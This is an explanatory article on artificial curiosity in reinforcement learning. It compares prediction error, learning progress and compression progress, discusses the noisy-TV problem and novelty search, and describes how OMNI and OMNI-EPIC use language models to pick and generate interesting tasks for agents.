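# Using Language Models' Sense of What Is Interesting to Repair Machine Curiosity

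## What goes wrong when a machine seeks novelty for its own sake?

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program for exploring or learning, whether or not it succeeds at a task that a person has set. Researchers have worked on them since about 1990. Curiosity can lead a program to distant goals that it would almost never reach by trial and error, and it might one day let a machine keep learning without people supplying new goals. A persistent weakness is that a program rewarded for novelty tends to settle on sources that teach it little, such as random noise or endless small variations on something it can already do. Since 2023, several groups have tried to correct this by asking a foundation model (a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad and mostly human-made data) which tasks are interesting.

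### Rewards from outside and from inside

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it can expect. In a video game, the reward might be the score. Researchers call this kind of reward extrinsic because it comes from outside the agent.

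Extrinsic reward works well only when it is frequent. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever reaches a reward there, so it has little to learn from. The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward for exploring or learning, so that the total reward at time $t$ is $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward and $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for a good grade.

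A simple intrinsic reward is based on visit counts. If the agent has been in a state $n$ times, it receives $1/\sqrt{n}$ for returning, so unfamiliar states earn more than familiar ones. Counting fails when the agent sees the world through a camera, because almost no two images are identical and nearly every state looks new. The agent then needs a measure of how new each state is.

The measure of novelty matters most in open-ended learning, where a system keeps setting itself new tasks and has no final goal. In an ordinary game, a poor measure slows the agent down, but the score still guides it towards the goal. An open-ended system has no such score, so it spends its time on whatever the measure favours.

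### Three ways to measure what is worth exploring

The oldest of the three measures is prediction error. The agent carries a model that predicts its next observation, and it earns reward when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write it as

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action. The function $\phi$ is a neural network that condenses the next observation into a short list of numbers, its features, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to those features. The reward is zero if the model gave the outcome a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. In their experiments, the team used a simpler version, the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

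Learning progress is the recent change in how well the agent predicts or performs. For a predictor, that is the error before a stretch of training minus the error after it. For tasks that the agent either completes or fails, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, use the success rate. They keep one running average of it, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a second, slower one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, and take the gap between them:

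$$LP = \lvert p_{\text{recent}} - p_{\text{gradual}} \rvert$$

If the recent average stands at 50% and the slow one still at 20%, the task scores 0.3. A task that the agent always fails scores zero, and so does one that it always completes. Because the formula takes the absolute value, tasks that the agent is forgetting score too. (The full method first reweights both averages, so that progress on tasks with low success rates counts for more.)

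The third measure, compression progress, comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the scheme that Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out, the agent stores its entire history of observations and actions and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits it saves:

$$r_{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

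The history is $h$, and $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that the compressor $p$ needs to reproduce it. If the old compressor needed a million bits and the improved one needs 940,000, the reward is 60,000. Both compressors must be compared on the same history, because otherwise every new observation would lengthen the description and count as a loss. Schmidhuber's example of a large saving is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that compresses the record of every falling apple.

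Learning progress and compression progress are closely related, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, distinguish them by what each one counts. Learning progress depends on the objective the designer picked and ignores the size of the model. Compression progress adds the bits that describe the model to the bits that describe the data given the model. A learner that merely memorises its data therefore makes no compression progress, because the bits it removes from the description of the data are added to the description of the model.

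### The noisy television

Prediction error is the crudest of these measures, but it works better than one might expect. Burda and colleagues trained agents on it in 54 environments with no extrinsic reward. One version scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and another, with enough parallel training, found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The team suggests that this is because game designers arrange levels so that seeking out what is new usually moves the player forward. If so, these results are partly due to human judgement about what a player should meet next.

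Rewarding an agent for prediction error can fail when the environment contains random events. Even with a perfect model of the world, the agent cannot predict the outcome of a random event. Its average reward then equals the event's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A fair coin yields one bit per toss. A television that jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels yields five bits per jump, on the thousandth jump as much as on the first. As the model improves, everything predictable in the environment stops yielding reward, but the television does not. The agent therefore stays with the source of pure randomness. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

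This was mainly a thought experiment for years, until Burda and colleagues built it. They used a simulated maze of nine rooms, in which the agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents with only that reward did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random.

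The television "drastically slows down learning", in the team's words, for both of the feature networks they tried. In runs that went on long enough, some agents still came to reach the goal consistently, so the distraction can be overcome, at least when an extrinsic reward pulls the other way. The experiment was also small and used a maze designed to provoke the failure, and the team had not seen the effect in their game experiments. But noise can also come from a game's controls. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a plain-language account of this line of work, describes playing Montezuma's Revenge through a controller that sometimes repeats the previous action, which is enough to make the passage from one room to the next unpredictable.

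Choosing better features does not solve the problem when the agent's actions affect the noise. One of the networks in the maze learned its features by predicting which action had led from one observation to the next. Such features tend to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest, so in principle they should screen out a television flickering in the background. But the extra action makes the noise depend on what the agent does, so the features preserve it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) likens this to handing the agent a remote control.

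The underlying problem is that prediction error has several sources. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues separate four: the model may have seen too few similar examples; the outcome may be random; the model may lack necessary information or be too simple for what it is trying to predict; or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The other three can keep the error high where more experience will not reduce it, and the agent cannot tell from the error alone which source is responsible.

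### Why progress measures drop noise

Schmidhuber met this difficulty early. His 1990 systems earned reward in proportion to the predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption, as he later put it, that a predictor with high error would go on to improve. In 1991 he changed the system to reward improvement instead of error. A second network in the new system learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise sent the predictor erratic signals, but these cancelled out over time, leaving the predictor almost unchanged. The second network could learn this, so the reward for watching noise faded.

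The argument is clearest in terms of compression. When an agent watches a screen of white noise, its record of what it saw has no pattern, so neither the old compressor nor any new one can shorten it. The two terms in the formula are equal and the reward is zero. In a dark room, the record immediately compresses to almost nothing, and after that there is nothing left to save, so the reward is again zero. Compression progress therefore treats the two situations alike, whereas prediction error treats them as opposites. Schmidhuber calls both boring. The agent is rewarded only for data with a regularity that it has not yet found but is able to find.

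This makes the measure relative to the learner. The digits of π look random under any simple statistical method, although a very short program generates all of them. A learner that cannot search for such programs would make no progress on π and would drop it along with the static. That is a sensible use of limited effort, but it means that anything the learner cannot yet learn counts as noise.

Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation because the model has to be tested repeatedly, before and after it learns. Burda and colleagues judged such methods too computationally demanding to scale, which is partly why they looked for another way to remove randomness from the prediction problem. Schmidhuber listed accurate and efficient measurement of progress as work still to be done. Success rates on a fixed list of tasks are easier to track than the error of a model of the whole world,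 and by 2023 Zhang and colleagues could treat learning progress as a proven tool for hard problems at scale, though they criticized it for a different reason.

### Learnable and pointless

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent guided by learning progress could go on rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely. The layouts are not random, so the agent makes real progress on each one. It fails at first, improves with practice, succeeds and moves on to the next. The team deliberately included tasks of this kind in their test environment, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, by turning a sensible task into numerical repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood, collecting three, and so on up to ten. These tasks are trivial variations, which are new and learnable but do not differ meaningfully from known tasks.

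An agent rewarded for learning progress can keep practising new cutlery layouts indefinitely, because there is no end of variants and each one that needs some practice yields some progress. A defender of learning progress could fairly reply that an agent that had really learned to handle cutlery would succeed at a new layout on the first attempt. Its success rate would start high and stay there, so its learning progress would be zero and it would move on without being told that cutlery is dull. This is right for a learner that generalises perfectly within a family of tasks. Real agents do not generalise that well, and even a capable learner needs a little practice on many variants, because balancing a fork on a glass is harder than placing one beside a plate.

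An agent rewarded for learning progress can earn more from trivial variations than from a useful skill. In its simplest form, learning progress is the rise in the agent's success rate. Summed over the whole time the agent spends on a task, it equals the final success rate minus the initial one, so no task can yield more than 1. Learning to boil water, from complete failure to complete mastery, yields 1. Learning a new cutlery layout that the agent manages 60% of the time at first and always in the end yields 0.4. Three such layouts together yield more than boiling water, and there is always another layout to learn.

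### Novelty search and the missing walls

The best-documented case of a formal measure of novelty satisfied by superficial difference comes from evolutionary computation, where programs improve by mutation and selection. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed a method called novelty search. Instead of selecting the programs that come closest to a goal, it selects those that behave least like any before them. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_i$, among the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

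$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

They tried it on simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that run close to the goal. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it ended up. Selection for closeness to the goal solved the hard version of the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in the dead ends. Selection for novelty solved it in 39 of 40 without using the goal at all. Once robots had reached all the easy places, they could only reach new ones by getting better at steering around walls.

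Then Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, which let robots wander off into the empty space around the maze. Novelty search now succeeded in 5 runs out of 100, although the formula, the robots and the goal had not changed. Without learning anything, a robot could wander off in a slightly different direction from its predecessors and score as well as one that had learned to get past an obstacle, and wandering off was far easier.

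Selection for closeness to the goal solved the open maze in only two of 100 runs, so the result is no argument for going back to explicit goals. Novelty search can also work when there are many ways to be different. In another test, in the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour by 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one, which gave 400 numbers and a vast space of possible behaviours, yet performance hardly suffered. They credit this to an evolutionary method that starts with simple neural networks and adds complexity slowly, so that chaotic paths turn up late. The number of possible differences seems to matter less than whether differences that are easy to produce count as novel.

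The designer decides which differences in behaviour count as novel. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of distance between behaviours has to fit the domain, and they advise ignoring aspects of behaviour unrelated to the goal, which requires someone to know what the goal is. They also saw that the maze's walls only postpone the problem. Long after a robot has reached the goal, novelty search can continue to produce robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze, perhaps with ever more complex controllers, and no human observer would care. "Functional complexity alone is not interesting," they concluded, and they left the gap between complexity and interestingness for future research.

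Zhang and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The empty space outside the maze and the television inside one are both degenerate attractors, meaning narrow patterns of behaviour that score well on a measure of novelty but teach little and are hard to leave. Because they arise in different ways, the table compares the measures for an imagined household robot that has a camera and has learned almost nothing yet. The entries follow from the definitions, not from an experiment, and "distance" is the novelty-search measure applied to what the camera records.

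| | Prediction error | Learning progress | Compression progress | Distance from past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a static-filled screen | High, and stays high | None | None | High, since no two frames match |
| Rearranging cutlery endlessly | Moderate, renewed by each layout | Some for every layout that needs practice | Some at first, then little until a new kind of pattern appears | Moderate, renewed by each layout |
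| Learning to boil water | High at first, then low | High while learning, then none | High while learning, then none | High once, then low |

In the long run, prediction error and distance both rank the static highest. Learning progress and compression progress stop rewarding it, but all four measures still reward the cutlery.

Compression progress comes closest to ranking the last two rows as a person would. Once the robot can describe forks and spoons on a table compactly, another layout saves it few bits, but what it learns about heat and water may shorten its description of much else that happens in a kitchen. However, the measure counts bits saved in describing the robot's own history. If the robot has spent a month at the cutlery drawer, most of that history is cutlery, and a slightly better description of cutlery could save more bits than the physics of boiling. Schmidhuber himself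 calls his notion of interestingness "pristine", meaning that it has no built-in connection to any benefit outside learning.

### Noise and triviality are different problems

A learner can find out whether something is noise to it by practicing and checking whether its performance improves, though this takes effort. Its performance record can't show whether a task is trivial. Suppose a robot takes a hundred attempts to learn to boil water and another hundred to learn to fold a napkin into a ninth decorative shape, with identical learning curves. Any formula that takes only the curve as its input must give both tasks the same score. To prefer boiling water, the robot needs other information about which differences matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber look for that information in the mathematics of compression, while Zhang and colleagues use a language model to draw it from human writing.

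A good sense of what matters would not solve the problem of noise either. Predicting next week's lottery numbers is new and would be well worth learning, but no amount of practice will help. Zhang and colleagues therefore still used learning progress to find the tasks their agent could learn, and used the language model only to decide which of those were interesting.

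## How does a language model pick interesting tasks for a learning agent?

Zhang and colleagues called this combination of learning progress and a language model OMNI, short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness. They used a language model because each hand-written measure of interestingness had produced some pathology when a program optimized it, and they expected another formula to do the same. People, however, can often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they write a great deal about what interests or bores them. A model trained on that writing should have picked up some of this sense, so it could serve as a model of interestingness, a foundation model that judges whether a task is new and worth learning.

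This argument generalizes from past failures, so a formula that nobody has found yet could still exist. It also assumes that judgments a language model learned from writing about human lives will apply to a list of tasks for an agent in a game.

### Finding what the agent can learn

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, developed the version of learning progress that OMNI builds on. They were training an agent to fetch any of 107 items in Minecraft on request. Learning progress measures how much the agent's success rate on a task is changing, so the agent stops practicing a task once that rate levels off. A common alternative was to pick tasks with a middling success rate, on the theory that they are neither too easy nor too hard, but this rule fails when luck limits success. For example, a player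 can collect jungle planks only if the game starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time, and the rule may keep assigning it the task.

Changes in success rate are hard to measure because each rate is estimated from a limited number of attempts. Estimates taken close together differ mostly by chance, but comparing estimates taken far apart obscures recent changes. Using two running averages is a compromise. The recent average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new measurement, and the slower one moves the same fraction of the way towards the recent average. If the fraction is a tenth and an agent's success rate jumps from 0 to 100% and stays there, the gap between the averages is 0.09 after one measurement, about 0.35 after ten and less than 0.03 after fifty. The task therefore gets attention only while the agent's success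 is new.

Before taking the gap, Kanitscheider and colleagues pass both averages through a function that magnifies differences between low success rates:

$$f(p) = \frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1-2p)}$$

With $p_\theta$ set to 0.1, a rise from 1% to 5% counts as 0.24, while a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 0.005. The team wanted an agent that could sometimes succeed at many tasks rather than master a few. Their curriculum (the rule that decides what the agent practises next) then gives 90% of the practice to roughly the top fifth of tasks.

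They also found a good reason to count losses as well as gains. When the curriculum followed only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot skills in cycles. As it got better at fetching saplings, it practiced more on the surface. This improved its other surface skills and led to still more practice there, while its mining skills decayed.

With target items chosen at random, the agent learned to obtain 17 of the 107 items, each at least 5% of the time. Bonuses for picking up items it could not yet fetch reliably raised the total to about 70, and the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82. The team plotted only one run of each version because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they found little variation between runs. The agent achieved this without a language model, in a game whose designers had already arranged the items into a long progression of tools and materials.

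### Asking for a verdict

To deal with trivial variations, OMNI prompts a language model, either GPT-3 or GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues write that the prompt gives the agent's aim, which is to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". It also describes the environment, including the objects that may appear and how tasks are specified. It then lists the tasks the agent does well and the tasks the model must label. A few worked examples show the model how to answer, and some of these already label numerical repeats of a task as boring.

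The model labels each task "interesting" or "boring" based on what the agent can already do. According to Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), whose software library *Syllabus* includes OMNI, the sorting begins with the task on which the agent has the highest success rate. The model then picks out the tasks that are uninteresting for an agent with that skill.

Suppose an agent collects a piece of wood 90% of the time, finds a drink 80% of the time, collects two pieces of wood 60% of the time and places a table 10% of the time. Collecting one piece of wood has the highest success rate, so it goes into the interesting set first. Given that skill, the model should mark collecting two pieces as boring, but not finding a drink or placing a table. Finding a drink is added next, then placing a table. If the model answers sensibly, the set ends up with one task from each family, usually the easiest.

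OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. Imagine 100 tasks with equal learning progress, 90 of them trivial variations and ten of them interesting. Without the language model, the chance that the agent's next task is an interesting one is 10%. With it, the chance is

$$\frac{10 \times 1}{10 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.001} = \frac{10}{10.09} \approx 99\%$$

Each trivial task now comes up about once in 10,000 draws, so labeling a task boring nearly excludes it. A useful task that the model wrongly labels boring would need a thousand times the learning progress of its rivals to get the same amount of practice, so the agent's own experience can hardly override the label. The task stays nearly excluded until the agent's record changes and the model labels it differently.

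### The experiments

The main experiment took place in Crafter, the two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft. The agent receives one request at a time and has 300 steps to carry it out. It earns 1 for success or loses 1 for failure, then gets another request, up to a total of 1,500 steps.

The task list had three parts. Fifteen were basic tasks, such as collecting coal, placing a furnace and making an iron pickaxe. Another 90 repeated tasks in larger numbers, up to ten for anything the agent can collect and up to five for anything it can make or place. The rest, which Sullivan and colleagues count as 1,024, were impossible tasks with a success rate fixed at zero. They represent the many things in a large world that a beginner cannot do.

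Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with two baselines, one that chose tasks uniformly at random and one that used learning progress alone. OMNI did significantly better than both, and the task list explains why. The table shows how practice would be divided in an idealised case where all 105 possible tasks have equal learning progress and the language model marks exactly the 90 repeats as boring.

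| How tasks are chosen | Basic tasks | Repeats | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.3% | 8.0% | 90.7% |
| Learning progress alone | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Language model alone | 1.4% | under 0.01% | 98.6% |
| Both | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Learning progress removes the impossible tasks, because an agent that always fails at them makes no progress. The language model removes the repeats. Neither helps the agent much by itself, at least on a list with these proportions, which the experimenters chose. Choosing tasks at random worked as badly as the table suggests. When Sullivan and colleagues tried it on the same list, their agent did little better than one that took random actions.

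They also rebuilt OMNI and the learning-progress baseline in their own library. Their agents' success rates matched those from the original code throughout training. This is good evidence that the Crafter result is not a programming accident. It is weaker evidence for the general idea, since they kept the original training code, task list and settings, and had advice from Zhang.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows short English instructions, and OMNI again outperformed both baselines. Their third setting was AI2-THOR, a three-dimensional simulation of household rooms, where they replaced the fixed list of tasks with new ones that the language model proposed endlessly. The model also wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each task. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) took this approach further.

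### No noisy television

None of these settings contained a source of noise like the television in the maze. The impossible tasks in Crafter are easy to rule out using learning progress, because their success rate never changes. Tasks that depend on chance are harder to rule out because their measured success rate keeps fluctuating.

Suppose a task amounts to calling a coin toss, and the agent's success is measured over four attempts at a time. The agent can learn nothing, but its results swing between 0 and 100%. With the averages described above, and leaving out the reweighting, the gap between them never settles at zero. Its average size is about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the peak for a task that the agent suddenly masters. One such task would do little harm, but a few hundred could take up much of the agent's practice. The language model might recognise a coin toss as pointless, but nobody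 tested this. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of Crafter in which the agent also has to stay alive, which brings more luck into its results, but that version still offered nothing random for the agent to get stuck on.

### How much judgment the verdicts needed

Recognizing that "collect seven wood" resembles "collect six wood" takes little sense of what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues checked this by replacing the language model with sentence embeddings, which turn each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. On plain numerical repeats, filtering by similarity worked as well as asking the language model. The main Crafter result therefore shows the value of removing near-duplicates, which a much simpler tool can also do.

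The language model did better than embeddings on compound tasks, which join simpler tasks in one instruction. A compound task shares words with its parts whether or not it requires anything new, so similar wording is a poor guide, and judging the task requires knowing what the agent would do. This result is the better evidence that the model contributes knowledge as well as a measure of similarity.

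When the list contained the same task under synonymous names, the model at first failed to treat the copies as repeats. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with a simple edit to the prompt, but the fix required a person who had noticed the failure and already knew the right answer. Nobody would be checking for the next kind of duplicate in a list that grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues also see a danger that an agent could exploit flaws in the model's judgment.

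### Did the experimenters decide the result in advance?

A sceptic could say that the Crafter experiment is circular. The experimenters decided that repeats were boring, filled the task list with them, showed the language model examples in which repeats were boring, and then found that the model helped the agent avoid them. Zhang and colleagues also compared OMNI with an oracle, which applies the experimenters' own labels without consulting a model, so that comparison only measures how closely OMNI agrees with the people who wrote the list.

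The scoring provides a partial answer. OMNI's agents also learned more tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone when the count included the boring tasks. Repeats make up 90 of the 105 possible tasks, so this count gives no special credit for the tasks the experimenters preferred. Someone who valued collecting nine pieces of wood as much as making an iron pickaxe would still choose OMNI.

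An agent learns more tasks when it practises most of them less, probably because skills in Crafter build on each other. The agent has to gather wood, stone and coal to make an iron tool, so practising toolmaking also gives it practice at many of the repeats. Practising collecting a ninth piece of wood helps much less with toolmaking. Sullivan and colleagues point out that Crafter and Minecraft are unusual in how neatly each skill makes the next one learnable, and they suspect that this makes methods for ordering tasks look better than they are. If the skills were unrelated, an agent that neglected 90 of 105 tasks would probably fail at most of them.

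So the verdicts were useful in an environment that suited them, by a standard that did not depend on the labels. But the agent may not have needed a language model to get this benefit. Sullivan and colleagues replaced learning progress with a simpler score called learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is zero for tasks that the agent always fails or always completes, and highest, at 0.25, for those it completes half the time. In Crafter, this score did significantly better than learning progress, and adding OMNI's filter to it brought no further improvement.

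That is the most damaging result for OMNI so far, because it comes from the environment where OMNI had its main success. Learnability doesn't measure what people find interesting. It gives "collect nine wood" and "make an iron pickaxe" the same score if the agent succeeds at each half the time. If removing the repeats no longer helps an agent trained with learnability, some of OMNI's original advantage may have come from making up for a weak measure of progress.

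However, learnability has the same flaw that Kanitscheider and colleagues found in middling success rates. Jungle planks would keep a score of 0.16 forever, and a coin toss would keep the maximum of 0.25, even though the agent was not improving at either. The Crafter list contained no task designed to expose this flaw. In a noisier world, an agent might still need to measure changes in its success rates, and then filter the tasks that this measure selects.

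### What the verdicts leave out

OMNI can only judge tasks that somebody can put into words. Sullivan and colleagues also tested methods for ordering tasks on Procgen, a set of simple video games, and on two much more complex games, NetHack and Neural MMO. They had to leave OMNI out of those tests because the tasks were numbered levels or maps, and a language model cannot judge how interesting a task is from its number.

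The model also receives no information about the agent except its success rates. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) instead shows a video-language model recordings of the agents at work and asks it to recommend the next interesting task. The paper tests this on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. In one recording, a team gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to the last remaining enemy. The team's win rate was 0%, so a score based on wins would have shown no progress. The video model recommended more practice at the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. This is a single example, but the method also beat a text-only version of itself and several methods based on numerical scores.

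OMNI also leaves out how tasks affect each other. It assesses whether a task is interesting given what the agent can do, but not what the agent could learn next if it mastered the task. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) separates three benefits of practising a task: the agent gets better at that task, it may immediately get better at others, and it may become able to learn things it previously could not. Learning progress on the task itself measures only the first of these benefits.

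Their method asks a language model, once and before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others. The answers form a network of links, each with a strength between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the score of a task $m$ is

$$S(m) = LP(m)\,\big[w(m) + \alpha D(m)\big]$$

Here $LP(m)$ is the agent's learning progress on task $m$, and $w(m)$ is how much the designer cares about that task. $D(m)$ is the total help that the task should give with other tasks the agent has not yet mastered, and $\alpha$ sets how much that help counts. A separate part of the method gives the agent some practice on tasks that it still fails but seems ready for, based on its current skills and the language model's advance judgments.

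The team tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter. The gains were large when they targeted a single difficult goal. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, compared with 2% using learning progress alone. They placed a furnace in 79% of attempts, compared with none. Agents that practised only the target goal had a 0% success rate at the end of training. These figures are averages over five runs that varied widely, and the comparison did not include OMNI.

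When all 256 goals counted equally, the advantage was modest. The standard agent learned somewhat faster at first but ended up at about the same level as with learning progress alone. An agent that could reuse skills learned for other goals as routines kept a lead, with an average success rate of 31.3% against 25.5%. Knowing which skills lead to others seems to help an agent more when it can reuse them.

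One of the single goals was to have 64 pieces of wood, a numerical target of the kind that counts as boring under OMNI's prompt. Agents trained with the full method reached it in 17% of attempts, while those guided by learning progress alone never did. The successful agents spent much of their early practice on smaller amounts of wood, which served as steps towards 64. Whether a repeat is trivial therefore depends on the agent's goal, but OMNI's prompt doesn't give the language model a specific goal to judge against.

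## What happens when the model also invents the tasks?

In its main experiments, OMNI chose from lists of tasks that people had written, so its agents could learn only what the experimenters had thought of. *OMNI-EPIC*, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, removes this limit by having language models propose each new task and write the program that simulates it (EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code"). A program can in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate, so the system need never run out of tasks. In practice, the team used a single physics simulator, which limited the tasks to what it can represent.

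### From a proposal to a trained robot

The system keeps an archive of tasks already tried and compares new tasks against it. Each entry holds an English description of the task and the code for its simulated environment. The archive began with three tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.

To propose a new task, the system picks an archived task at random and uses embeddings to find the most similar tasks, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. It shows these to the language model Claude 3 Opus and asks for a task that the robot could learn next and that is novel, useful to people, creative or surprising. The team chose similar examples over contrasting ones so that new tasks would build on earlier tasks.

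Claude then turns the description into Python code that sets up the objects, moves them, gives the reward and ends the attempt. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and has up to five tries to fix the code.

The proposed task then goes through a second check of whether it is interesting, in which GPT-4o compares it with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. The team added this check because the generator sees only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task it was not shown, and because they expected models to be better at judging tasks than at inventing them. The prompt tells GPT-4o to count a task as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to people. This test is easy to pass. A task with an even chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, would pass 97%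 of the time.

A simulated R2-D2 robot trains on each task that passes. It can drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. Training starts from the policy learned on the most similar task in the archive and lasts two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. Each task gets its own policy, so the system never produces a single policy that can do every task.

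Finally, a success detector determines whether the robot has learned the task. A language model also writes this code, which is separate from the reward. For "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed at each moment, while the detector only checks whether the robot has passed a certain line. If the robot fails, the language model can simplify the environment or change the reward. A task that the robot still cannot learn enters the archive as a failure.

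One task from the team's main run shows how these parts work together. The robot had already learned to cross the bridge with gaps, and then a second bridge whose five segments rose and fell by a metre every two seconds. The generator received these tasks among its examples and proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments. The task passed the second check, and the robot started training from the policy it had learned on the moving bridge. It learned to cross, and the system added the task to the archive as a success, where it could serve as an example for later proposals.

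### Two hundred tasks without a robot

Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations without training, counting every task as learned. The tasks spread well beyond the initial three to include moving platforms, levers, a dodgeball arena, a busy restaurant where the robot waits on tables, and a building site where it clears debris around a working bulldozer.

The robot cannot do some of these tasks as described. The team's published prompt states that the robot can push objects but cannot pick them up or carry them. Yet the description of the building-site task requires it to pick up bricks, metal and planks and put each in the correct bin. The task's code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the piece touches its bin, which is a solid block. A robot could therefore finish the task by pushing debris against the blocks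 and driving back to its starting corner. It would practise this coded version, even though the description is what makes the task sound interesting.

### Runs with a robot

The team ran the full system with training five times. In the main run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one task. The generator also adjusted to failures. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the generator left pushing out of later platform tasks. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

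The team then changed parts of the generator's input to see what mattered. Each row of the table describes one run.

| Change to the generator's input | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random, not by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No request for tasks the robot can learn | 0 |

In the last of these runs, the model still had to propose interesting tasks, and the robot learned none of them. As in Crafter, a sense of what is interesting helped little without a way to find what is learnable. The comparison is imperfect because the changed prompt also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which probably made the tasks harder.

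All these counts depend on the success detector, whose code can differ from the task description, as the building-site code did. In one task, the robot must push a two-metre cube until it is entirely inside a circular zone. The detector checks only the cube's centre, so a cube half outside the zone can pass.

To find out how often such errors matter, the team had 50 people read task descriptions, watch videos of the robot's attempts and judge whether it had succeeded. They agreed with the detector 72.7% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement. In the main run, the detector recorded success on 16 of 22 tasks. If the videos had a similar mix, people who answered at random but said "success" as often as the detector did would have agreed with it about 60% of the time.

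A further experiment tested whether the tasks build on one another. The team trained robots on the same 25 generated tasks, either continuing from an earlier policy or starting from scratch each time. The median success rate was 63.2% with earlier policies and 36.8% without, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Earlier tasks therefore seem to have prepared the robots for later ones. Since both groups practised the same tasks, the experiment cannot show whether choosing interesting ones helped.

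### Who grades the progress?

To test that, the team removed the judgments of interest by deleting the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipping the second check. In another version, they removed the archive. They compared both versions with the full system in two ways.

One was a count of achievements. An older measure, ANNECS (Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved), counts the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent and that the system eventually solves. Despite its name, it does not test whether a task differs from earlier ones in any way that matters. The team therefore added a condition and called the result ANNECS-OMNI:

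$$\text{ANNECS-OMNI} = \sum_t L_t\, S_t\, I_t$$

For each task $t$, $L_t$ is 1 if its difficulty is suitable, $S_t$ is 1 if the system solves it, and $I_t$ is 1 if a foundation model classifies it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. Otherwise each is 0. Leaving out $I_t$ gives plain ANNECS.

The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, but the added condition partly measures the method by its own standard. Before training on any task, the full system asks a language model nearly the same question and discards the tasks that fail. The condition removed nothing from its score, so its ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI results were identical. The version without judgments of interest had no such screening, so the condition could only lower its score.

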